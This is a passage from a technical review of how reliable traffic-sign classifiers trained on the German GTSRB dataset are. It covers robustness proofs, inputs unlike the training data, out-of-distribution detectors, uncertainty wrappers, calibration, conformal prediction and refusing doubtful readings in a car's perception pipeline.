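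No one can prove that a classifier is locally robust for all possible pictures, unless it always gives the same answer. If a program gradually turns a picture of a 30 sign into one of an 80 sign, the classifier's answer has to change somewhere along the way, and the pictures just before and after that point are almost identical. A useful general guarantee would have to be limited to pictures of real signs, and nobody has a formal definition of those.

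The choice of budget is an equally serious problem, because a correct proof for the wrong set of changes can be irrelevant to driving. Darkening a picture by 20% lowers a white pixel by 51 levels, and moving a sign sideways by one pixel can turn white into black at the edge of a digit. Both changes are harmless to a driver but lie far outside a budget of two levels.

Verification researchers have addressed this by proving how classifiers behave under more realistic changes. They describe a change by a few numbers, such as an angle, instead of letting thousands of pixels vary independently, and calculate which pictures those numbers can produce. Ladner and colleagues include two examples. In one, the tools have to prove that a classifier of indoor objects gives the same answer when the camera moves or turns, and the best of them proved this in 93 of 100 cases and refuted it in six. In the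 other, a second network generates slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the best tools proved 64 of the 72 cases and refuted the other eight. The proofs about slanted digits cover only images that the second network can generate, so their realism depends on that network.

The camera movements are also tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. With rotations that small, covering up to 15 degrees in either direction would take 60,000 separate proofs for each picture.

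The closest work on traffic signs that Postovan and Erașcu found is *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which verifies that a classifier's answer stays the same when something hides part of the picture. Its GTSRB networks have 70 to 1,300 neurons and no convolutional layers, and they cover only some of the classes or pictures.

The framework that Wicker and colleagues use can also express a narrower property than full robustness, namely that no permitted change to a picture of one class makes the classifier assign it to another specified class. An engineer could try to prove that no such change makes the classifier read a 30 as an 80, even if some change might make it read a 20. This would direct the effort at the most dangerous mistakes, and it may succeed where a proof against every wrong answer fails.

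## Inputs at the edge of the training data

A proof of local robustness covers only images that differ slightly from one the tester already has. On the road, a classifier also has to handle signs, places and lighting that appear in no GTSRB image. Test accuracy is a poor predictor of how it will perform on these, because accuracy is an average over the conditions in the test set.

### How an average hides a bad condition

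Suppose a tester groups the test pictures by condition, such as sunshine, shade and rain. The total error is then a weighted average:

total error = sum of (share of pictures × error rate) over all conditions

If 0.1% of the test pictures show a sign against a low sun and the classifier misreads half of them, these mistakes add 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points, to the total error. In the official test set, that would be about 13 pictures, less than half of one track, with six or seven mistakes among them. The standard error of the 2011 winner's score was larger than 0.05 percentage points even if the pictures are treated as independent, so nobody would notice the problem from the overall score.

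The formula also limits the error rate in any one condition. No single term can exceed the total, so that rate is at most the total error divided by the condition's share of the test. For a classifier with a total error of 0.25%, the limit is 2.5% for a condition that makes up 10% of the test and 25% for one that makes up 1%. If the share is 0.25% or less, the classifier could misread every picture in that condition. The total error sets no limit for a condition that is missing from the test.

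A condition missing from the training data may still be common on the road. Suppose a classifier is 99.5% accurate by day and 50% accurate at night, and that a fifth of its use is at night. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 99.5 + 0.2 × 50 = 89.6%. The overall error rate is then 10.4%, about 21 times the daytime rate of 0.5%, although the classifier is the same, and 96% of its mistakes happen at night. The 50% is an assumption. GTSRB contains no night pictures, so it can't be used to measure the real figure.

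### The edge of the data and the boundary between classes

The edge of the training data, where examples become scarce, is different from a decision boundary, where the classifier's answer switches from one class to another. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) illustrates the difference with handwritten numerals. A scrawl that could be a 1 or a 4 causes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the input itself, so more training can't remove it. A neatly written Roman IV is clearly a four, but a network trained only on Arabic numerals can't be expected to recognize it. This causes epistemic uncertainty, which better training data would reduce. On the road, a distant speed limit sign that could read 30 or 80 causes aleatoric uncertainty, while a clear, close view of a sign missing from the training data causes epistemic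 uncertainty.

A classifier's confidence mostly reflects how far an input is from a decision boundary, which can be misleading beyond the edge of the training data. With two classes, if one scores m points more than the other, softmax gives it a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−m), which is 88% for m = 2 and 98% for m = 4. Suppose the largest difference for any training picture is 4. In a linear classifier, the difference grows in proportion to the distance from the boundary, so an input twice as far away as that picture gets m = 8 and a confidence of 99.97%, although there is no training data in that region. Networks that use weighted sums and set negative values to zero consist of many linear pieces, so they can behave the same way, at least until the pixel values reach their limits.

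Scarce data also leave the position of the boundary uncertain. When there are few examples on both sides, many different boundaries fit the training pictures equally well, and which one a network learns depends on chance factors such as its random starting weights. With many examples on both sides, every well-trained network has to put the boundary in nearly the same place.

### What GTSRB leaves out

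The way the Bochum group collected the pictures gave the dataset several edges.

- Light. At night, which the daytime video leaves out, a sign's reflective coating returns the light of the headlights, and the surroundings are mostly black.
- Country. Every sign is German.
- Camera. One camera recorded everything, so a network can come to depend on quirks of its lens, such as colour fringes.
- Season. The recordings from March, October and November include neither midsummer nor midwinter.
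- Classes. The 27 classes that the group dropped are missing.

The dropped classes affect accuracy even on the roads where the group filmed. Of the 2,416 signs in the video, 688 are missing from the dataset. Some of these belonged to the 43 remaining classes but had tracks that were too short, and the published totals don't include the number that belonged to dropped classes. If 100 did, a GTSRB classifier would misread at least 4% of the signs on the same route, about 16 times the error rate of the best networks on the official test.

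GTSRB also lacks some ordinary speed limits, with signs for 20, 30, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 and 120 but not 40. Germany has also introduced new signs, including one in 2020 that forbids cars to overtake bicycles and motorcycles. It is round with a red border, like the older "no overtaking" sign, and a GTSRB classifier might well confuse the two. None of the studies described here tested signs introduced since 2010, so the size of that problem is unknown.

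A GTSRB classifier still assigns each of these signs to one of its 43 classes, and its confidence can be close to 100%. A speed limit sign for 40 has the same red ring and final zero as several other limits, so a network can assign almost no probability to triangular and blue signs. Because it was trained to distinguish sharply between the digits on speed limit signs, one of those limits may still score far higher than the others.

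### Tests across an edge

The simplest test divides the dataset by brightness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* reports an accuracy of about 50% for classifiers trained on dark GTSRB pictures and tested on bright ones. This happens to match the figure assumed above for night driving, but it doesn't measure accuracy at night. Both groups of pictures come from daytime video, and a car that goes out at night faces the opposite change, from bright pictures to dark ones.

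Zhao and colleagues ran the largest test on signs from other countries. They repeated their German experiment for eight more countries, each time training the 19 models without pictures from that country and then testing them on its signs. The table shows three of the models.

| Country left out of training | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (GTSRB) | 94.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
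| Belgium | 95.1% | 95.3% | 96.2% |
| China | 92.6% | 94.4% | 95.0% |
| United States | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.5% |
| Slovenia | 85.0% | 93.0% | 94.4% |
| Poland | 84.6% | 86.2% | 97.2% |

On German signs, the best of the 19 models misread about 5%, roughly 20 times the error rate of the best networks trained on GTSRB. These models had to choose among 454 classes instead of 43, which may explain part of the gap. Foreign collections also differ from one another in camera, weather and image quality as well as sign design, so the table can't show which of these caused the errors.

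A classifier trained only on GTSRB would face a harder test, because its training data covers one country instead of most of the world. In the Austrian pictogram study, a change of design alone lowered the networks' accuracy by about 15 to 23 percentage points, which gives some idea of the loss.

Zhao and colleagues also measured accuracy on rare classes, which are in the training data but near its edge. In classes with fewer than 40 test pictures, and so fewer than about 180 training pictures, ResNet50's accuracy fell to 83.8%, from 92.6% on the full test set. MobileNetV3, a small network meant for low-cost hardware, fell from 92.7% to 80.9%, and CLIP fell only from 95.3% to 92.9%. The true losses could be larger, because some test signs may also appear in the training data. When the researchers divided the collection, they kept each picture together with its artificially altered copies,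 but apparently not with other pictures of the same physical sign.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If a classifier has to classify every input, a second program can try to detect inputs that don't resemble the training data. This program, called an out-of-distribution detector, gives each input an outlier score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The main detectors differ in what they use to calculate the score.

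The simplest way to detect an unfamiliar input is to check whether the classifier's highest confidence is low. But softmax confidences depend only on the differences between scores, so they don't show whether all the scores were low. The energy score does, because it is the negative logarithm of the sum softmax divides by, which is the sum of e raised to each score. It is −4.2 for scores of 4, 2 and 1 but 95.8 for scores of −96, −98 and −99, so the second input stands out even though its confidences are the same.

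Other detectors measure distance in feature space. Features are the outputs of a network's last hidden layer, which are used to compute the final scores. The small network described at the start has 128 of them. The Mahalanobis method records the average features of each class and how much they vary, then measures how far a new input is from the nearest class, in units of that variation. A difference of 3 is unusual for a feature that typically varies by 1, but ordinary for one that typically varies by 3. An ensemble instead averages the confidences of several networks trained from different random starts. Their predictions tend to differ more where training data are scarce, which lowers the average confidence.

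A newer approach checks the network's output against what people know about signs. Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, trained three networks to recognise a sign's class, colour and shape. They wrote one rule for each of the 43 classes, for example that a stop sign is a red octagon. A Markov logic network learns a weight for each rule from ordinary signs, and each broken rule adds its weight to the outlier score. The stop sign rule has a weight of about 4.9, so the score rises by that amount if the class network outputs "stop" and the shape network outputs "round". An engineer can see which rule caused an alarm, which is hard when the score is a distance in 128 dimensions.

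Researchers usually compare detectors by the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector correctly flags against the share of familiar ones it wrongly flags, as the threshold changes. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested the detectors on GTSRB signs mixed with eight sets of unfamiliar images, which were photographs of scenes, objects and nature, and two kinds of random noise.

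| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate when it catches 95% | False alarms in 12,630 signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 98.96% | 3.04% | 384 |
| Energy score | 99.05% | 3.58% | 452 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.23% | 1.85% | 234 |
| Ensemble | 99.80% | 0.86% | 109 |
| Rules alone | 86.16% | 93.76% | 11,842 |
| Rules and ensemble | 99.89% | 0.54% | 68 |
| Rules and ensemble, trained with outliers | 99.95% | 0.13% | 16 |

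The ensemble has a nearly perfect AUROC of 99.80%, but when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, it also flags 109 of the 12,630 genuine test signs, more than three times as many as the best classifiers misread. Whether that is acceptable depends on how common unfamiliar images are. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the ensemble averages 0.95 correct alarms and 8.6 false alarms per 1,000 images, so only about one alarm in ten is correct.

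The detector performs poorly with rules alone because nearly all real signs satisfy their rules, so it can separate only the images that break one. An AUROC of 86% therefore implies that about 72% of the unfamiliar images broke a rule and 28% satisfied theirs by chance. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the detector would also have to flag images that break no rule, and those include almost every real sign.

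Adding the rules to the ensemble cut its false alarms by more than a third. The learned weights seem to matter little for this, because an earlier version with strict, unweighted rules had a false alarm rate of 0.48%. It is plausible that road signs don't need weighted rules, since a stop sign is always red. Keeping the class, colour and shape networks separate does matter. When they shared all but their final layers, the AUROC of the rules alone fell to 53.6%, presumably because the networks then made the same mistakes, so their wrong answers agreed.

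How well a distance detector works also depends on the features it uses. In *A Novel Statistical Measure for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Data Quality Assurance*, Ouyang, Echizen and Seo (2023) used features from a network trained to reproduce GTSRB pictures, not to classify them. With these features, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 97.9% for handwritten digits, 71.3% for random noise and only 62.4% for the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10. Their method, which tries to rebuild each input's features from those of its nearest neighbours in the training data, raised these scores to 99.9%, 77.0% and 91.5%.

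### Near misses and disguised noise

Images of digits, bedrooms and noise are far from the training data, and a car's sign finder would rarely pass them to the classifier. A sign for 40, a speed limit missing from the training data, is much closer. If the classifier reads it as 50, the colour network correctly outputs "red" and the shape network correctly outputs "round", so the sign satisfies every rule for the 50 class. Rules about colour and shape therefore can't catch an unseen speed limit. Measuring distance from the training data may not catch it either, because the sign's features probably lie among those of the other speed limits. Training on 42 of the classes and checking whether a detector flags the 43rd would test this, but none of these studies did so.

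*Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) tested three monitors on a small network trained on GTSRB. The test inputs mixed GTSRB signs with either Belgian signs, which are close to the training data, or CIFAR-10 photographs, which are far from it. ALOOC tries to redraw the input as a known class and checks how well it succeeded. Outside-the-box checks whether the network's internal values stay within the range seen in training. ODIN uses an adjusted version of the network's confidence.

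| Monitor | Belgian signs missed | False alarms | CIFAR-10 photographs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOOC | 49% | 50% | 37% | 56% |
| Outside-the-box | 11% | 61% | 9% | 79% |
| ODIN | 0% | 99% | 2% | 100% |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude from these results that the monitors are no more accurate than a random one. The monitors also reduced performance on familiar signs. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.96 alone and between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor that could cancel its answers.

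The contrast with the Markov logic study is partly due to how the threshold is chosen. AUROC covers all thresholds, and finding the one that catches exactly 95% of unfamiliar images requires examples of those images. Ferreira and colleagues tuned their monitors using only familiar data, as a carmaker would have to if it didn't know what the car would encounter. Their network was also much smaller and simpler.

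Some of the figures probably understate what the monitors can do, though. ODIN's threshold was the lowest confidence it had given to any training picture, which should have let nearly all familiar signs through, yet it flagged 99% of them, which suggests a fault in the set-up. The benchmark also treats every Belgian picture as belonging to an unknown class, although Belgium and Germany share many signs. If a monitor let through a Belgian stop sign that had been correctly read as "stop", the benchmark would count it as a missed unfamiliar input.

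An image that looks nothing like a sign can be designed to get past a detector. In *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020) used a GTSRB classifier that was more than 99% accurate and produced an image for each of the 12,630 test signs that looks like noise to people. The classifier's 128 features for each noise image were almost identical to those for the matching sign, usually with an average difference below 0.1% of the largest feature. Any detector that uses only those features must treat the noise and the sign alike. The result does not apply to detectors that compare the input with a reconstruction of it, because the reconstruction would look like a sign and the input would not. Such images are unlikely to arise by accident, so they matter more for security than for ordinary driving.

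### Models trained on the web

Vision-language models are trained on enormous numbers of images and texts, mostly from the web, and can answer questions about a picture without task-specific training. Their training data probably includes signs from most countries, at night and in snow, so it is reasonable to hope that an image would have to be much more unusual to fall outside it.

In *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on 901 GTSRB pictures. They took only one picture from each track, which avoids near-identical pictures, and asked each model to choose from the list of 43 classes. GPT-4o was 71.1% accurate, Qwen-VL Max 47.1% and the smaller Llama 3.2 37.1%. CLIP, which they tested by matching each picture to the class names, reached 18.9%. All the models did much better than guessing, which would give about 2%, but far worse than the linear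 baseline of 2011. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their accuracy, as did replacing the single question with a series of simpler ones about features of the sign.

The figures depend heavily on the wording of the question, and the ones above come from the best of up to ten versions. They are also out of date as a guide to what AI can do, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the study did not test the much stronger models that have appeared since.

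Somewhat newer models had similar trouble with more elaborate signs. *SignReasoner* (2026) tested models on signs that give directions, assign lanes or warn of construction, whose parts have to be understood together. The best model, InternVL3 with 78 billion weights, got 68.0% right without special training, and a version about a tenth of the size got 54.1%.

Training on signs makes a much bigger difference. In the worldwide collection, Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP identified 6.6% of the pictures correctly without further training and 95.5% with it. LLaVA, which joins an image network to a language model, went from 10.6% to 94.1%. When the training text also described where each sign occurs and what rule it expresses, LLaVA reached 97.0%, the best result in that comparison. CLIP's results on rare classes and Polish signs suggest that pre-training on the web still helps, but it did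 not replace training on pictures of signs.

Text inputs can also fall outside the training data. CLIP was 95.5% accurate after training with class names alone, but 67.4% accurate when Zhao and colleagues added the descriptions of scenes and rules at the test stage. The images were the same and the added text was correct, but the training data had not included class names in that form.

*SignRAG* (Zhu, 2025) uses pre-trained models in a way that suits new signs better. A vision-language model describes the sign in words, and a search program uses the description to find the most similar designs in a database. A language model then chooses among them. Zhu applied this method to 303 regulatory signs from Ohio's official manual, with no training on photographs of them. If a country introduces a sign, an engineer only has to add its design to the database, whereas a GTSRB classifier would need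 new photographs and retraining.

A database can still be incomplete, so the system needs a way to report that a sign matches nothing in it. In principle, a vision-language model could describe an unknown sign or answer that the sign isn't on the list. But Mesabah and colleagues instructed their models to answer only with one of the listed classes, so the models had no more opportunity to do this than a network with 43 outputs has.

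## Estimating during driving whether a reading is wrong

A classifier that has to name every sign is less dangerous if a separate run-time monitor estimates how likely each answer is to be wrong, so that the car can reject the doubtful ones. Out-of-distribution detectors can flag unknown signs, but rain or a dirty lens can also make a familiar sign hard to read. In those cases, the monitor has to assess the viewing conditions.

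Test accuracy averages over conditions such as weather. Suppose a classifier misreads 10 of 100 test pictures: 2 of the 80 taken in clear weather (2.5%) and 8 of the 20 taken in rain (40%). The overall error rate of 10% is a poor estimate of the chance of misreading any single picture. In *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, Baumann and Schön (2024) object that most published error bounds for classifiers also hold only on average over all inputs.

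### Calibration and the Brier score

Error estimates are calibrated if readings with an estimate of 10% are wrong 10% of the time, and likewise for every other value. A monitor that outputs 10% for each of 100 readings, 10 of which are wrong, is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help the car decide which readings to refuse.

The Brier score also reflects how well a monitor tells easy pictures from hard ones. It is the average squared difference between the estimated probability of an error and the outcome, which counts as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct reading, so lower scores are better. The monitor that always outputs 10% scores (10 × 0.9² + 90 × 0.1²) / 100 = 0.09. One that outputs 2.5% in clear weather and 40% in rain scores 0.0675. A third, which outputs 1% in clear weather and 10% in rain, also separates easy pictures from hard ones but underestimates the chance of error in both,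 and scores 0.0857.

The score has three parts:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

The variance is p(1 − p), which depends only on the classifier's overall error rate p, so the monitor can't change it. Here the variance is 0.09. Resolution measures how far the estimates separate groups with different error rates, and is 0.0225 for both monitors that use the weather. Unreliability is the average squared gap between the estimated and actual error rates. It is zero for the second monitor and 0.0182 for the third.

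A network's confidence is often too high. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a common correction, temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by one number before softmax. Dividing scores of 4, 2 and 1 by 2 lowers the highest confidence from 84.4% to 62.9%. Developers choose the number using labelled pictures outside the training set. The correction never changes the classifier's answer. It also uses the same number for every picture, so it can't fix a classifier that is overconfident only in rain.

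### A wrapper around the classifier

Fraunhofer IESE, a research institute in Kaiserslautern, developed a monitor that explicitly considers the conditions, and introduced the method in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (2019). *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) describes how it works.

1. The wrapper treats the classifier as a black box. It needs the classifier's answers but not its weights.
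2. Developers list quality factors, such as rain or a dirty lens, that could make a reading worse. The car measures each factor with a sensor or a separate program, for example a network trained to detect rain.
3. A program learns a decision tree from pictures for which it knows both the factors and whether the classifier was right. Each branch asks one question, such as whether the rain exceeds a certain strength, so that each final group, or leaf, contains pictures with a similar risk of error.
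4. Developers run new pictures through the finished tree and count the errors in each leaf. From this count they calculate an upper bound on the leaf's error rate at a chosen confidence level.
5. A separate check estimates the chance that the car is outside the system's intended scope, for example by comparing its GPS position with the borders of Germany. The wrapper combines this with the bound from the leaf.

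The fourth step limits how finely the tree can divide the conditions. At 99.9% confidence, a leaf with 200 independent pictures and no errors gets a bound of 3.4%, because 0.966²⁰⁰ is about 0.001. A bound of 0.72% requires about 960 pictures without an error.

An engineer can follow the branches of a decision tree to see why an estimate is high, which is much harder with a neural network. But the estimates jump at the branches. In Gerber and colleagues' example of pedestrian detection, a person 15.1 metres away could get a very different estimate from one 14.9 metres away. They tested five smoother replacements on simulated street scenes. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising by Brier score, but they are harder to interpret and take longer to run.

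The wrapper also depends on good measurements of the quality factors. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes a network that could supply some of these measurements. It estimates how degraded the camera image is and processes about 440 images a second, but its alarm thresholds need calibration for each type of vehicle.

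### The experiment on GTSRB tracks

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested an uncertainty wrapper on the 1,307 tracks in the official training archive. GTSRB doesn't record the conditions in which each picture was taken, so they simulated nine defects: rain, darkness, haze, natural backlight, artificial backlight, dirt on the sign, dirt on the lens, a steamed-up lens and motion blur.

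The researchers used 522 tracks for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing. They made 28 versions of each calibration and test track, with defects drawn from 2.7 million realistic settings based on German weather records and street locations. All pictures in a version had the same setting, except that motion blur and artificial backlight could vary. The researchers kept ten consecutive pictures from each version, starting at a random point.

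The classifier misread 7.89% of these pictures when it judged each one alone. Groß and colleagues then combined the frames by voting: the car's answer at any moment was the most frequent one so far, with ties going to the latest. This lowered the error to 5.57% on average over the ten positions, and to 3.69% at the tenth. Voting can't help before the third frame, because if the first two disagree, the second one's answer is used, just as it would be without voting. Some of the improvement along the track comes from the sign getting larger, which also makes single frames easier to read.

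To estimate the error of the vote, the wrapper used four more factors: the share of frames that agree with the vote, the number of frames so far, the number of different answers, and the summed certainty of the agreeing frames. The first and last alone were enough to reach the best Brier score. At 99.9% confidence, the wrapper's lowest error bound was 0.72% and applied to 65.9% of the cases. The original single-frame wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to little more than half as many cases.

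The stated 99.9% confidence is probably too high, because the 109,760 pictures in the calibration set show only 392 physical signs. If all versions of a sign succeeded or failed together, even a perfect record on 392 signs would support a bound no lower than 1.7%. The simulated weather makes the versions only partly independent.

The bound also applies only to conditions like the simulated ones. The calibration and test pictures came from the same simulation, so the test couldn't show whether real rain or dirt causes different errors. All the pictures were within the intended scope, and Groß and colleagues left out the scope check. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the wrapper would respond to an Austrian sign or to a 40 km/h speed limit sign, which GTSRB doesn't include.

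### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

A simpler way to estimate the chance that the readings from several frames are all wrong is to multiply their individual error probabilities, which assumes that the errors are independent. If two readings each have a 5% chance of being wrong, this gives 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. But if the 5% is the chance of glare that makes the sign unreadable, the glare will usually still be there in the next frame, so the chance that both readings are wrong stays close to 5%, about 20 times the calculated value.

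If r is the correlation between the two errors and p the error rate of each frame, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and r = 0.5, this is 2.6%, still ten times the result for independent frames. The error from assuming independence grows with the number of frames. Multiplying ten estimates of 5% gives about one in ten trillion, but if glare persists across all ten frames, the true probability stays near 5%.

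Groß and colleagues compared this rule with several others. The last two columns of the table are in thousandths. The last column shows the part of the unreliability that comes from underestimating the error.

| Error estimate | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames, no vote | 0.0661 | 0.94 | 0.007 |
| Vote, latest frame's estimate | 0.0498 | 1.12 | 0.039 |
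| Vote, product of all estimates | 0.0490 | 5.65 | 5.6 |
| Vote, highest estimate | 0.0588 | 10.02 | 0.0005 |
| Vote, lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 1.52 | 0.18 |
| Vote, extended wrapper | 0.0356 | 1.01 | 0.0 |

Multiplying the frames' estimates produced a slightly better Brier score than using the latest frame's estimate, although its overconfidence was more than 140 times as large. The Brier score squares the difference between two probabilities, so estimating a 0.25% chance of error when the true chance is 5% adds only 0.0023 to the score. This 20-fold underestimate matters a great deal for safety, so overconfidence needs a separate check.

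Using the highest estimate avoids overconfidence but usually exaggerates the risk, so the car would reject many good readings. Using the lowest relies on the frame with the most overoptimistic estimate. The extended wrapper avoids both problems by learning from whole tracks how often the vote is wrong.

Averaging confidences over frames can cause the opposite error. Meding, Bodin and colleagues (2023), in *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, tested classifiers on real footage of 30,000 signs from several European countries, with 11 frames per sign. Averaging was much more accurate than using a single frame, which supports Groß and colleagues' finding with simulated defects. But the averaged confidences were less well calibrated than those from single frames. Meding and colleagues suggest that averaging lowered them too far, and that calibration on single frames doesn't carry over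 to sequences. Running a different member of an ensemble on each frame improved the calibration without extra computation, though it remained worse than for single frames.

### Sets of possible signs

Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes instead of one class with an error estimate. If a developer chooses an error limit of 5%, the sets should contain the true class at least 95% of the time. For each class, the program measures how unusual the picture would be for that class, for example by counting how many of the most similar training pictures have other labels. It then calculates the share of pictures in a separate calibration set that are at least as unusual for their own true classes, and keeps the class if that share exceeds 5%. If the set contains 30 and 80, the program can't tell which of those two speed limits is on the sign.

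The guarantee requires the calibration pictures and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information (*Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) gives the formal condition). *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021) reports a test on GTSRB with an error limit of 1.7%. The sets missed the true class for 1.7% of shuffled single pictures but for 5.6% of pictures from complete tracks, which do not meet this condition.

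They attribute the difference to the dependence between successive frames, but the way they split the data is probably a larger cause. They took the shuffled test pictures from the same tracks as the training and calibration pictures, so the network had already been trained on those signs, while the complete tracks showed new ones. Calibrating on signs absent from the training data would probably have given a more realistic limit.

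Boursinos and Koutsoukos also made the system wait until several frames in a row gave the same single class. Longer waits mostly reduced the error rate. But at 25 frames a second, waiting for ten frames takes 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 11 metres. When they set the error limit below 0.3%, the system never reached a decision.

Conformal guarantees also hold only on average over all conditions. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) explains that a separate guarantee for each group of inputs, such as each class, takes a lot of data because each group needs its own calibration set. The rarest GTSRB classes have only about nine physical signs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the guarantee can fail when conditions change.

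*COLEP* (2024) tries to strengthen these guarantees by adding rules about a sign's shape, border colour and content. It aims for prediction sets that remain valid under attack. Its tests on 12 types of GTSRB sign use a target of 90%, which allows one set in ten to miss the true sign.

Baumann and Schön calculated a lower bound on the probability of the chosen class for each image. With 1,000 training pictures of ten GTSRB signs, this guaranteed probability barely reached 50% even for the clearest test picture. With 10,000, the method could confidently identify three of the ten signs. The bound depends on a known limit to how sharply the class probabilities change between similar images, and they chose that limit based on a much simpler artificial problem.

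### When to refuse a reading

A classifier with a reject option can decline to answer. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits Chow's 1970 work with the basic rule, which is to refuse whenever answering has the higher expected penalty. If the penalty is 10 points for an error and 1 for a refusal, the classifier should answer only when the chance of error is below 10%. For the 100 pictures described earlier, answering every time gives a penalty of 100 points. Refusing the 20 rainy pictures gives a penalty of 40, with 20 points for the refusals and 20 for the two remaining errors.

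*Improvement of Rejection for AI Safety through Loss-Based Monitoring* (Scholz, Hauer and colleagues, 2022) describes a second network trained to predict which GTSRB pictures a small classifier would handle badly. The paper compares this network with a simple rule that refuses any reading with a confidence below 80%.

| Method | Refused | Wrong, share of all pictures | Wrong, share of accepted readings |
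|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 0% | 9.52% | 9.52% |
| Second network | 44.69% | 2.11% | 3.8% |
| Confidence threshold | 14.81% | 2.29% | 2.7% |

The second network left slightly fewer errors in total, but mainly because it rejected three times as many pictures. The readings it accepted were wrong more often than those that passed the plain threshold. However, it caught errors at all levels of confidence, while the threshold lets through every error above 80% confidence. Scholz and colleagues consider those errors the most critical, because nothing else warns the car about them. But the second network also rejected every picture of three rare classes and did little to reduce confusion between speed limits.

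### What the car does with a doubtful reading

A refusal improves safety only if the car has a safer alternative. The car can ignore the reading, adopt the lower of the possible limits, or warn the driver. Ignoring a doubtful limit of 80 is harmless if the car is already keeping to 50, but ignoring a doubtful stop sign may be worse than acting on it. A warning helps only if the driver is paying attention, and a driver who gets many needless warnings may stop responding to them.

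In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) describe two main ways to choose a safe value. An uncertainty supervisor replaces any estimate that is too uncertain with a default, such as the worst case. A safety margin selector uses the probabilities of all possible values to find the least restrictive one that is safe enough. Suppose a classifier gives calibrated probabilities of 97% for a limit of 80, 2.5% for 50 and 0.5% for 30, and the car may accept a 1% risk of choosing too high a limit. Driving at 80 carries a 3% risk and driving at 50 a 0.5% risk, so the selector chooses 50, whereas a supervisor with a default of 30 would choose 30.

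Either method can also allow more uncertainty when an error would do less harm, for example at low speed. In a simulation of trucks following each other, the researchers estimated road grip to find the shortest safe gap. The average gap was 14.7 metres when always assuming the worst case, 12.6 metres with a supervisor that used a fixed threshold, and 10.4 metres with a selector that adapted to the situation.

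A safe default can be hard to find. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) points out that the choice of default may depend on what the system perceives, in which case the fallback also requires reliable perception. Slowing suddenly to 30 km/h is sensible in a village but dangerous on a motorway, so the car has to identify which kind of road it is on.

Strict thresholds can also make a classifier useless. A car that accepted GTSRB readings only at the wrapper's lowest bound would reject about a third of them. The truck simulation assumed a much stricter limit, an error probability of one in 100,000 with a driver supervising and one in a million without. The wrapper's best bound, 0.72%, is 720 times the looser limit, so a car that applied either limit would reject every reading. Reading signs may not need such a strict limit, especially if the car only displays the result.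 If it does, supporting a bound of one in 100,000 at 99.9% confidence would take about 690,000 independent calibration pictures in a single leaf, all classified correctly.

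## From cropped images to a vehicle that must be safe

A run-time monitor of the classifier can assess only the readings that reach it. It cannot detect failures outside the classifier, such as when the car never finds a sign in the camera picture, or reads a sign correctly but applies it to the wrong lane.

### From camera to dashboard

A typical system for reading speed limits works in seven steps.

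1. A camera behind the windscreen films the road.
2. A detector searches the frames for signs and draws a box around each one.
3. A classifier assigns a class to the picture inside the box. GTSRB tests only this step, and it uses boxes that people drew.
4. A tracker links the boxes that show the same physical sign, so that the car can combine several readings.
5. A program decides whether the sign applies to this vehicle, in this lane, at this time. A limit may be meant for an exit lane, for trucks, or for the hours printed on a small plate below the sign. GTSRB crops end just outside the sign's edge, so they leave such plates out.
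6. The car compares the result with the limit stored in its map. The map may be out of date, and the camera may have missed a sign behind a truck.
7. The car displays the limit, warns the driver or adjusts its speed.

Errors accumulate from one step to the next. If a car finds 95% of signs and correctly classifies 99.5% of those, it correctly identifies 0.95 × 0.995 = 94.5% of all signs. If it then judges correctly 97% of the time whether a sign applies, the figure drops to 91.7%.

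A GTSRB score can't directly replace the 99.5%, because that figure must be measured on signs the detector found, cropped to the boxes it drew. A detector's box may cut off part of a sign, which makes classification harder. But detectors also tend to miss the small, dark signs that a classifier would misclassify, so the remaining signs may be easier to classify than average.

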